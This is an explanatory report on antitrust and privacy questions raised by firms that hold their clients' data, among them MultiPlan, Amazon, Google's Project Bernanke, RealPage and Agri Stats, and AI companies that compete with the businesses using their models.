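UnitedHealth once controlled the benchmark. In 1998 it bought two databases of medical charges and combined them in a subsidiary, Ingenix, which was insurers' main source of charge data for about a decade. The resulting rates were lower than doctors expected, and patients received larger bills. Kennelly (2025), a federal judge, writes in *Case Management Order No. 14* that UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to shut the database down and pay $50 million toward an independent one, FAIR Health, after an investigation by New York's attorney general.

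Ingenix later became OptumInsight, the unit that Nichols expected to guard rival insurers' data. The Ingenix case is consistent with his finding, because those insurers used the same low figures and saved money too. But it shows the limits of his argument, because concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to protect its paying customers, and the people Ingenix's figures hurt were patients and doctors.

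Several large insurers had to use FAIR Health for at least five years. When that obligation ended, they moved to MultiPlan, a data company now called Claritev. Its Data iSight tool recommends a payment based on what the service costs the doctor and the median payment for similar services. These recommendations tend to be lower than the older benchmarks. MultiPlan also negotiates for insurers, and a doctor who accepts its offer gives up the right to bill the patient for the rest.

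Suppose a doctor bills $1,000. In the past, the insurer might have paid $700, and the doctor could have asked the patient for the remaining $300. If MultiPlan recommends $400 and the doctor accepts, the insurer saves $300, the patient saves up to $300, and the doctor loses up to $600. MultiPlan's fee depends on how far the payment falls below the original bill, according to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*. If the fee were 5% of the difference, MultiPlan would earn $30, plus $5 for each further $100 it cut from the payment.

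More than 700 insurers and other payers have contracts with MultiPlan, which processed over 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019. The doctors and hospitals suing it say they accept its first offer more than 95% of the time. Kennelly thought this made sense, because a doctor would rather have a guaranteed partial payment than try to collect the full amount from a patient.

The plaintiffs argue that the insurers used MultiPlan to coordinate lower payments instead of competing. In June 2025 Kennelly let the plaintiffs' antitrust claims go ahead. He found too little support for the claim that MultiPlan itself competed with the insurers in this market, but thought it plausible that the insurers had coordinated through it. The insurers pointed out that each could adjust the tool's settings. Kennelly answered that an agreement to keep prices within a low range is still price fixing. He had to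 assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so his ruling does not establish that anyone conspired.

MultiPlan denies wrongdoing and says it only recommends rates. Kennelly noted, however, that MultiPlan's contract with Aetna barred the insurer from reducing a rate that MultiPlan had negotiated for it.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a case by a group of anesthesiologists against MultiPlan and a UnitedHealth company. The court said low payments may injure doctors but that this "is not an antitrust injury", according to Bloomberg Law's *MultiPlan, UnitedHealth Beat Appeal Over Reimbursement Rates* (2026). It also treated MultiPlan and UnitedHealthcare as vendor and customer. The *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) pointed this out in a similar suit against Zelis, a competing pricing company, but the judge let that suit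 proceed the next month.

The cases before Kennelly are moving slowly toward trial. The Colorado Medical Society, one of the plaintiffs, reports in its *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) that on June 24, 2026 he refused to let the defendants argue that the plaintiffs' own improper billing should count against them. Two days later the court allowed plaintiffs in the test cases who had sued only MultiPlan to add 17 insurers as defendants. HFMA reports that 36 test cases are pending, with trials expected in early 2028, and that the plaintiffs put their damages at more than $100 billion before tripling.

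Arizona's attorney general filed a separate suit in June 2026, according to *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga* in Becker's. MultiPlan also received a grand jury subpoena in 2024, but says the Justice Department has never told the company that it is a target.

A class action makes a similar allegation about ClaimsXten, the program that UnitedHealth had to sell. It alleges that the program let four of the five largest American insurers coordinate cuts to what they paid on claims (Romero, 2026, *One algorithm allegedly turned rival insurers into a $20 billion cartel*). Selling the program to an independent owner addressed the worry that UnitedHealth would spy on its rivals, but it could not stop rivals from using the same program to pay doctors less, if that is what they did.

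MultiPlan's clients are insurers, and no plaintiff in these suits accuses it of using the insurers' data against them. If the plaintiffs are right, MultiPlan used what it learned from all its clients to help them at the expense of the doctors they pay, much as tenants say landlords did with rent-setting software. The insurers would then have little reason to object, and the doctors could not protect themselves by switching to another company, because they never chose MultiPlan.

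### Health assistants and the limits of privacy law

Some AI assistants for doctors also rely on money from drug companies. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from published research, has been free for verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising, including drug advertising. A labelled advertisement is more honest than a prompt that the advertiser secretly helped to write. A Practice Fusion employee made a similar distinction in 2014, warning a colleague that paying to influence clinical decisions "has legal implications", unlike a marketing banner. But an assistant receives the doctor's question, so it can show her a drug advertisement just as she is choosing a treatment.

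Patients already tell general assistants a lot about their health, as Zaman and Hoque found when they audited ChatGPT conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. It said it would not use conversations there to train its main models, a stricter rule than the one it applies to conversations about money. When it announced advertising in ChatGPT the same month, it said ads would not appear near conversations about health. When Anthropic let Claude connect to medical records, it also said it would not train on users' health data.

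American law leaves much of this to the companies' promises. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, clearinghouses, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle records for them. It binds an AI company that a hospital hires to summarise its records, but it usually does not apply when a patient downloads the same records and uploads them to a consumer assistant. The patient then has to rely on the company's terms, general consumer protection law and, in some states, newer health data laws.

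HIPAA also stops applying once a company has removed the details that could identify a patient. The company can remove a fixed list of identifiers, such as names and exact dates, or have an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Change Healthcare licensed such data to data companies and life sciences firms. It did not sell the data to other insurers, and its contracts often restricted what buyers could do with it.

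Removing patients' names leaves most of the commercial information intact, because the law does not require a company to remove the insurer's name or the price. Suppose 400 claims without patients' names show that a clinic accepts $900 for a scan from one insurer. Another insurer that pays the clinic $1,100 can now demand the same rate. If the clinic agrees, it loses $200 on each scan that insurer covers, even though nobody has learned anything about any patient.

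## What have antitrust cases found about firms that hold their clients' data?

Rival insurers feared that UnitedHealth would use their claims data to compete with them. The doctors suing MultiPlan allege that insurers used it as a shared adviser to pay doctors less. Antitrust authorities have dealt with both problems in other industries. Amazon held data from sellers it competed with, and Google ran auctions in which it also bid on behalf of some of its clients. RealPage advised landlords and Agri Stats advised meat companies that were supposed to compete with each other, and the alleged victims were the landlords' and meat companies' customers.

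Most of these cases ended in settlements, so there were few findings that anyone broke the law. But the settlements specify what a firm may do with its clients' data.

### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs for independent sellers. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating Amazon's use of those sellers' data in July 2019. It sent Amazon formal objections on 10 November 2020, taking the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in France and Germany, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022).

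The data covered each seller's shipped units, revenue, visits to its offers, past performance, and customers' guarantee claims. When the Commission announced its objections in 2020, it said that Amazon's retail staff could see large amounts of this data. It said the data also flowed directly into the retail business's automated systems, which combined it across sellers and used the results to adjust Amazon's own offers.

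Suppose a seller spends a year finding out which kettle customers want. Anyone can see the kettle's price and reviews, but Amazon can also see that 9,000 people looked at it last week, 400 bought it, and the seller has only 100 left. Amazon's software can then order the same kettle so that it is in stock when the seller runs out. The Commission was concerned that Amazon could avoid the normal risks of retailing because its sellers had already taken them.

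Combined data can still reveal a single seller's sales. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Scooped Up Data From Its Own Sellers to Launch Competing Products* reported that Amazon let staff use "aggregated" data, which could mean data from as few as two sellers. In one report on a car-boot organiser, one small company made 99.95% of the sales. Amazon said it prohibited staff from using individual sellers' private data to launch its own products, and it opened an internal investigation.

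Amazon offered commitments to end the case, and the Commission consulted sellers and others on the first version between 14 July and 9 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Amazon reach agreement to close two investigations* (2022). The Commission made the final version legally binding on 20 December. IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022) reprints the press release.

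Amazon promised not to use non-public data from its sellers' activities in its own retail business. The promise covers employees and automated tools, individual and aggregated data, and both Amazon's own-label products and the other brands it sells. Amazon separately promised not to use what it learns through Prime about delivery companies' terms and performance to help its own delivery business.

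An independent trustee monitors compliance, and sellers and carriers can complain through a central channel that Amazon added after the consultation. The data promise lasts five years. If Amazon breaks the promise, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving that Amazon broke competition law.

The Commission accepted Amazon's commitments without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, so a seller suing Amazon for damages can't use the decision as proof of wrongdoing. Amazon disagreed with several of the Commission's preliminary conclusions.

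In a related case, the Commission did reach a finding. In November 2024 it fined Meta €797.72 million, partly because of the terms Meta imposed on rival classified-advertising services that bought ads on Facebook and Instagram. Those terms let Meta use data from the rivals' ads to benefit Facebook Marketplace. Meta denied using the data that way and said it would appeal. The case suggests that a dominant firm can be penalized for reserving too broad a right to its clients' data. Farmers Business Network's terms also reserve such a right.

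### The rule for the largest platforms

The European Union turned Amazon's promises into a general rule for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed the prospect that the Digital Markets Act would outlaw such favouritism in *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022).

Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The ban covers data that those businesses or their customers provide or generate, including clicks, searches and views, and anything the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activity. It also covers aggregated data, so a platform can't avoid the ban by averaging data from several sellers. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024.

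The words "in competition with business users" leave a gap in Article 6(2). A platform that uses a seller's records to copy the seller's kettle is competing with that seller. But the article does not clearly forbid using the same records to work out how high a fee the seller would tolerate, because the platform is then exploiting a customer rather than competing with one. The article also does not cover public information such as prices, reviews and sales rankings.

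The Commission's first fines under the Act concerned other rules. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for how it sought users' agreement to combine their personal data. That July it began consulting on its first review of the Act and asked separate questions about AI. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. If they are found to be gatekeepers, Article 6(2) would protect the businesses that store their data and run their software there.

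### Does Amazon enter its sellers' markets?

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with complementors*, measured how often Amazon starts selling products that its sellers already offer. They recorded 163,853 products, across 22 subcategories, that only independent sellers offered on Amazon's American site. Ten months later, Amazon was selling about 3% of them itself.

Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself when the product was popular and had good reviews. This fits the sellers' complaint that Amazon targets their successful products, and counts against the idea that it mainly enters where sellers are serving customers badly. Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon entered with similar ones it had left alone. They found that shipping costs fell and demand rose, so customers gained something, but Amazon's entry seemed to discourage small sellers from expanding on the site.

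The study can't show whether Amazon used private data to choose these products, because a retailer with no access to sellers' records might have picked many of the same ones using public reviews and sales rankings. It also counts a product as entered when Amazon starts selling the same item, rather than a copy of it.

### Google's changes to its clients' bids

Google has clients on both sides of the advertising market. Publishers used one Google program, its *ad server*, to manage and sell advertising space on their websites. Small advertisers used another, Google Ads, to bid for that space, and Google's exchange, AdX, held the auctions. Google therefore knew the lowest price a publisher would accept before placing an advertiser's bid.

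In January 2013 Google began to use this knowledge to win more auctions. Google typically kept 14% of what an advertiser paid, according to *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York. A $10 bid normally left $8.60 for the publisher. If the publisher wanted at least $9, Google could take $1 instead of $1.40 and complete the sale on its own exchange.

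That December Google added a program called *Project Bernanke*. About half the ad space offered on AdX was going unsold, so Google lowered its clients' bids in some auctions and used the savings to raise their bids in others. The share of auctions that Google Ads won rose from 34% to 41%.

Texas and other states alleged that publishers unknowingly paid for Google's Project Bernanke. Google described AdX, its ad exchange, as a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. *Texas v. Google* (2022) summarises the states' allegations that Google charged the advertiser the second-highest bid, paid the publisher the third-highest, and put the difference into a pool for raising other bids. The states claimed that this reduced some publishers' revenue by up to 40% and brought AdX an extra $230 million a year. The court found these claims plausible for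 part of the market, but did not decide whether they were true.

Leaving Google's fee aside, suppose a publisher has two advertising spaces. The bids for the first are $15, $12 and $10. Under the alleged scheme, the winner pays $12, the publisher gets $10, and Google puts $2 into the pool. For the second space, the publisher wants at least $6 on AdX, but Google's client bids only $4. Google adds the $2 from the pool and wins the space. The publisher receives $16 for the two spaces.

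If nobody else wanted the second space, the publisher would have received $12 without the scheme, so the scheme earned it an extra $4. But if another exchange would have sold that space for $4.50, the publisher lost 50 cents and the other exchange lost the sale. Telling whether a client gained or lost requires knowing how the auctions would have turned out if Google had not changed them.

The original version gave each publisher some protection, because Google kept its average share of that publisher's sales at 14%. In August 2015, Google relaxed this rule with "Global Bernanke", which let its share vary somewhat between publishers. Google could then use money it saved on one publisher's ad space to help win another's.

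Google admitted in a court filing that it had not disclosed the details of Project Bernanke to publishers, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*. Google denied having an unfair advantage and compared its data to what other buying tools held. J. Douglas Zona, an expert for the advertisers, replied that Google could not have changed bids the way Project Bernanke did without information available only through its ad server.

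Google's advantage largely disappeared in 2019, when it changed the auction format and began telling all bidders the minimum price at the same time. Zona himself concluded that the old bid adjustments no longer applied after that. Google removed the advantage by sharing the information with every bidder, and didn't have to withhold it from its own buying tool.

Zona estimated that advertisers who paid by the click had overpaid by about 4.5% because of Project Bernanke. He first estimated the damages at $305 million, then at $233 million using a second model, and stood by both figures. Google's experts pointed out that more than half the purchases he counted went through AdSense, a separate system for small publishers where Google had not used Project Bernanke. Castel found that criticism persuasive.

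In December 2025 the judge refused to let the advertisers sue as a group. About 59% of them had not used Google Ads while the project was running, and their only remaining representative was a California lawyer who had spent $487.78 over three months in 2016. The project had also raised some prices and lowered others, so an average would not show which advertisers had lost money. Clients of an adviser that set personal prices would face the same difficulty, because each would have to prove a different loss.

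Castel did not decide whether Project Bernanke was illegal. In a separate case brought by the US government, a Virginia court ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges. PPC Land's *Court clears path for private damages in Google ad tech cases* lists the practices that Google can no longer defend in the private cases, and Project Bernanke is not among them. In September 2026, the Virginia court declined to break up Google's advertising business, according to SiliconANGLE's *In landmark ruling, court declines to break up Google's advertising business* (2026).

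### Rents based on other landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords sent it private information about their rents and leases, and that it used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords.

Advertised rents are public but can be misleading. If a building advertises apartments at $1,800 a month and offers the first month of a one-year lease free, tenants pay an average of $1,650. A landlord across the street who sees only the advertised rent may not realise how weak demand is. Software with access to both buildings' leases can show whether the neighbour is discounting or filling its apartments at full price.

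This knowledge can weaken competition even if it makes the recommendations more accurate. A landlord with ten empty apartments would normally cut the rent, since he can't be sure his neighbours will keep theirs up. If the software uses their data to advise him to wait, and gives them similar advice when they have empty apartments, tenants miss out on the lower rents. ProPublica reported that, according to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Rents may have been rising anyway, so this does not show how much the software added. A lawyer for RealPage said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

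In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement, subject to court approval, that sets different rules for recommending rents and for training the underlying model. According to the law firm Fenwick's analysis, *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information to recommend rents. For training, RealPage may still use other landlords' private data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease.

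RealPage also may not use models that estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). A model could still learn from private data that apartments in Texas are easier to rent out in June than in January, but not that tenants near a certain hospital in Dallas will pay $80 more or that nearby buildings have stopped offering a free month.

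RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned competing landlords' prices. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* reports that the settlement includes no fine or finding of wrongdoing.

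The department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, called it "as good as any relief we would get". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) said it gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The critic has a point about training, since a model can still learn from competitors' old leases how much rents can rise before tenants leave. But without current data, the software can't tell whether competitors are keeping rents up or cutting them this month, which matters most to a landlord deciding whether to cut the rent.

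States that had joined the case against RealPage have continued it. RealPage argued that its federal settlement made their claims pointless, and a group of the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for tenants who sued RealPage and many landlords, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settlements cover people who rented at properties licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, and the companies that settled deny all wrongdoing.

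### How much did the software raise rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, then compared those companies' buildings with others in the same market. Rents in buildings with the software rose more when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak. So the software helped landlords respond to the market, which sometimes benefited tenants.

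To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily tenants switch buildings when rents change. They then calculated the rents landlords would have set if each had maximised only its own profit, and the rents if users of the same software had maximised their profits together. Actual rents fitted the second calculation better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each apartment.

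This is good evidence that shared software can raise rents, but it depends on how well the economists estimated tenants' choices. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure much higher, at about $70 a month. Even $25 a month comes to about $2.1 billion for every million apartments over the period that the tenants' settlements cover, nearly six times what the tenants will share before legal costs.

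Tenants can be worse off even if the landlords never coordinate. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models a software company that sells a pricing program to competing firms and wants to sell to as many of them as possible. The company gains little by keeping prices high all the time, because a firm could then refuse to buy the program, charge slightly less and take its competitors' customers. So in the model the average price stays the same, but prices respond more strongly to demand than they would if each firm had designed its own program. That raises the firms' profits and hurts their customers.

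Suppose that in a busy month 700 people will rent at $500, and each $1 increase drives one away. In a slow month 300 people will rent at $500, and each $1 cut brings in one more. If landlords charge $500 in both months, they rent out 1,000 apartments in total and collect $500,000. If they charge $600 in the busy month and $400 in the slow one, the average of the two rents is still $500 and they still rent out 1,000 apartments, but they collect $520,000 because more people rent in the expensive month than in the cheap one. The tenants as a group end up $30,000 worse off, measured by what the apartments are worth to them minus the rent they pay.

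Harrington's result creates a problem for regulators. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that prices responded more strongly to demand, which could happen without any agreement or exchange of private data. The RealPage settlement restricts the data landlords share, but a program using only public information could still raise rents in busy months.

### Agri Stats and the price of meat

In the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the government alleges that Agri Stats collected data from nearly all the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors. It says that when a processor signed up, a specialist spent two to three weeks connecting its accounts to Agri Stats' systems. Agri Stats could then download the processor's ledgers directly, including the customer's name and the price for every sale.

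Agri Stats checked processors' data, converted them to common measures and sent each processor books of comparisons hundreds of pages long. Its weekly chicken sales reports usually came out on Thursdays with the previous week's prices. Processors had to share complete data to receive any, and Agri Stats told them which competitors were taking part. The reports hid some names, but the government said they contained enough detail for processors to forecast what their competitors would do.

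Farmers Business Network also compares members' prices, but its members are buyers, who can use a lower price elsewhere to bargain for a discount. Agri Stats' clients were sellers, who could raise their own prices when they saw that a competitor charged more. An executive at Smithfield, a pork company, summed up Agri Stats' advice as "Just raise your price."

Suppose five processors sell chicken at $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10 a pound. The average is $2.00, and the two cheapest raise their prices to match it. The new average is $2.03. If the three processors now below the average match it, it rises to nearly $2.05. Prices keep rising toward $2.10, although the processors have agreed to nothing and each has only stopped charging less than the average. Prices rise this way only if no processor decides to win customers with a low price.

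According to the government, Agri Stats discouraged processors from cutting prices to sell more. It ranked them by profit margin, and some used the rankings to set executives' bonuses. Suppose a processor sells 1,000 pounds of chicken at $1.00 a pound, and each pound costs it $0.80, for a profit of $200. If it cut the price to $0.96 and sold 1,400 pounds, it would earn $224, but its margin would fall from 20% to about 17%. The price cut would help the processor and its customers but might cost an executive a bonus.

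Agri Stats refused to sell these reports to the restaurants and shops that bought the meat. It also shared pay information with the companies that paid farmers and workers but withheld it from the farmers and workers themselves. According to the Western Livestock Journal, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with close competitors that they consider too sensitive for the wider market.

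The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023 and settled in May 2026, the month the trial was due to start, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). Neeley (2026) reported in *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* that Agri Stats also agreed to settle private lawsuits over chicken, pork and turkey. When the government published the terms in June, they still needed the judge's approval, and the public had 60 days to comment.

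Agri Stats would have to stop sharing most data about individual companies or plants, and stop sharing sales reports and other private pricing information among competing processors. The data it could still share would have to be at least 45 days old on average. It would also have to sell most of its information to anyone on reasonable terms, and a trustee would monitor the company.

The 45-day age limit restricts Agri Stats less than it seems to, because the government had complained that the company's monthly reports gave processors a "near-real-time" view of their competitors with data that were 30 to 60 days old. The ban on sharing prices probably restricts it more. RealPage's 12-month limit is much stricter, and Fenwick links it to the usual length of a lease. How quickly information goes out of date depends on the business, so no single age limit would suit every adviser.

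Selling the data to meat buyers should help them bargain, because a supermarket that can see processors' costs falling has a reason to ask for a discount. But wider access to information can help sellers coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. Buyers had the figures too, but sellers could now see and match any discount a competitor offered. This supports keeping the ban on current prices even if everyone has access to the other data.

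### What this means for a smaller adviser

An AI adviser to a few thousand farms is unlikely to be dominant and is far too small to be a gatekeeper. The European case against Amazon depended on dominance, and Article 6(2) applies only to gatekeepers. If a small adviser started selling seed it had chosen by studying its clients' harvests, these rules would not stop it. Its clients would have to rely on their contracts and other areas of law.

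They could still ask for Amazon's commitments in the contract. The most useful is the ban on using clients' data in competing businesses, whether through staff or software and whether or not the data are aggregated. At a provider with 20 employees, the person who chooses which seeds to sell may also read the yield reports. Separating the two jobs could cost more than selling seed would earn, so a small provider might do better not to compete with its clients. The contract also needs a way to check compliance, because a client can't inspect the provider's systems. As the models of imitation showed, a data ban may lead a firm to copy more if copying is profitable even without the data.

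The RealPage and Agri Stats cases are more relevant to a small adviser, because the law on agreements between competitors applies even if the adviser itself is not dominant. The important factor is how much of the relevant market its clients control. A program used by 2% of the country's dentists would probably have little effect on national prices. But if eight of the ten dentists in one town used it to set their fees, their patients could have the same problem as tenants whose landlords used RealPage, and few of them would know that the dentists shared an adviser.

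An AI adviser could follow RealPage's distinction between recommending a price and training a model. When a dentist asks what to charge for a crown, the adviser would use her own records and public prices, not what other clients charged last week, though its model could have been trained on older data. Removing the other dentists' names would not be enough, because RealPage's software could use a building's leases to recommend a rent without naming the building.

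The same limits would ruin some services that help clients. If FBN had been limited to comparing seed prices by state and after a year's delay, its members could not have used the comparisons to bargain for the current season's seed, and its analysts could not have reported zone pricing within Illinois. The limits make the most sense when an adviser helps competitors set the prices they charge. Pools of buyers need fewer limits, unless the buyers are powerful enough to push down what their suppliers or workers earn, as the government feared with the pay data that Agri Stats gave to meat companies.

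In Agri Stats, the government also objected to the company's consulting, in which the same employee often advised several competing processors at once. Restricting data would not address that objection. An AI assistant can similarly advise every dentist in town at the same time. If it tells each of them not to offer discounts, fees may stay high even if it never passes one dentist's data to another.

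## Do AI companies compete with the businesses that use their models?

Farmers Business Network learns from thousands of farms, but it built its assistant on OpenAI's language model, so it is a client too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models to businesses, including software firms that turn the models into tools for programmers, lawyers or bankers. The AI companies now sell such tools themselves, and in the summer of 2026 some of their business customers complained loudly about it.

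Alex Karp, the head of the data software company Palantir, made the best-known complaint on CNBC on 1 July. He said businesses were "livid" about "paying for tokens that create no value" while handing over their data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026). AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. Semafor quotes him adding, speaking as a customer, "and they're going to get my IP".

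David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and a longtime critic of Anthropic, wrote online that Claude Code, Claude Legal, Claude Security and Claude Science each expanded into a field where companies were already building on Anthropic's models. He summed up Anthropic's strategy as "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly."

Karp acknowledged that he has a commercial interest in this. *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (Higgins, 2026) points out that Palantir sells software that sits between an AI model and the business using it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Karp directly. But at an investors' event in June, someone had asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of health care, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called it "a fair question", since Anthropic both builds models and sells applications,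 but said that Claude Code had not killed Replit or Cursor, two competing programming tools, and that "we're not trying to be market replacers".

AI companies plainly do enter their clients' markets, as Sacks complained. Karp instead feared that they would take their clients' know-how, which nobody has proved. Critics also accuse AI companies of cutting off clients that become rivals, and there are a few documented cases.

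### Selling both the model and the product

Programming tools are the clearest case of an AI company entering its clients' market. Cursor built its tool largely on Anthropic's models and was one of the company's best customers when Anthropic launched a rival tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held more than 70% of it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, and the share prices of the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. OpenAI has its own programming tool, Codex, and its *Service terms* (2026) also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services.

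AI companies have a strong reason to compete with the businesses that use their models. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that the leading models are so similar that competition will push the price of using them down toward the cost of running them. The industry expects to invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a 5% profit margin, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, so AI companies would much rather sell software.

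An AI company that enters a client's market can lose some of what it earns as a supplier. Suppose a programming app charges each user $20 a month and pays the AI company $12 for tokens that cost $5 to produce. The AI company earns $7 per user. If it wins a user over to its own app at $20, it earns $15. But if competition pushes the price down to $13, it earns $8, only $1 more than before. A client that matches that price keeps $1 per user after paying for tokens, down from $8. The AI company can therefore ruin a client without earning much more itself, and it doesn't need the client's data to do so.

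Clients can also grow alongside a supplier that competes with them. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, said in July that it was processing 14 times as many tokens as six months earlier, although Anthropic had entered its market. Programmers and lawyers also benefit from having more tools to choose from. The objection to an AI company entering its clients' markets is stronger if it can also shut its competitors out or use what they told it in confidence.

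### The Windsurf cut-off

Windsurf, another programming tool, ran on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings notes that Anthropic was also beginning to sell Claude Code to the customers Windsurf wanted. Both motives are plausible, and the public facts don't show which mattered more.

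Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor. OpenAI and xAI were rival model makers, so Windsurf is the only one of the three whose main business was an application built on Claude. One case is thin evidence of a general practice, but it shows that a provider can cut off a business that builds on its model.

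The contracts could allow more cut-offs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service" unless Anthropic approves. Read literally, this could cover any programming or legal app, because Anthropic now sells its own. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans. According to Brookings, Google's customers "may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, which has since been updated, forbade customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing models.

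Anthropic can also suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, or end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A legal software firm that spent two years building on Claude could have a month to move to another model.

### Has anyone proved misuse of clients' secrets?

There is no public proof that an AI company has used a business client's confidential data to build a competing product. The nearest thing to evidence is a case from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been doing closely related work and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

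Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether the model had seen those drafts. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked about training. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. According to Chavez's *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore* (2026),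 OpenAI said on 10 September that an internal review had confirmed that his prompts had no influence.

The mathematics partly supports OpenAI. For the Euler equations, a simpler version of the problem that leaves out friction, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid, while OpenAI's agents solved the case without one. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly. But only OpenAI could check what its model had learned from, and its answer became much firmer within two days. A client with the same suspicion would be even less able to settle it alone.

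OpenAI started work on 1 September because it heard rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. Chavez, who runs a privacy software company, argues that the rumour was valuable even if OpenAI never saw a draft, because it was enough to put 10,000 AI agents to work on the same problems. A business that keeps its solution secret may likewise lose its lead if a better-funded company learns what it is working on.

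### What "we do not train on your data" leaves open

The promise not to train applies mainly to business accounts. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", and OpenAI will not use such content "to develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly agrees". Anthropic does train on personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Even then, it may train on feedback and on conversations flagged for safety review, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can also opt out. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into her personal account may therefore put it outside the protections her firm's lawyers negotiated.

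Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with business clients restrict other uses of client content besides training. Anthropic treats the content as confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. OpenAI may use it only as necessary to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Searching a law firm's uploads for product ideas would very probably break either company's contract, even if no model were trained on them.

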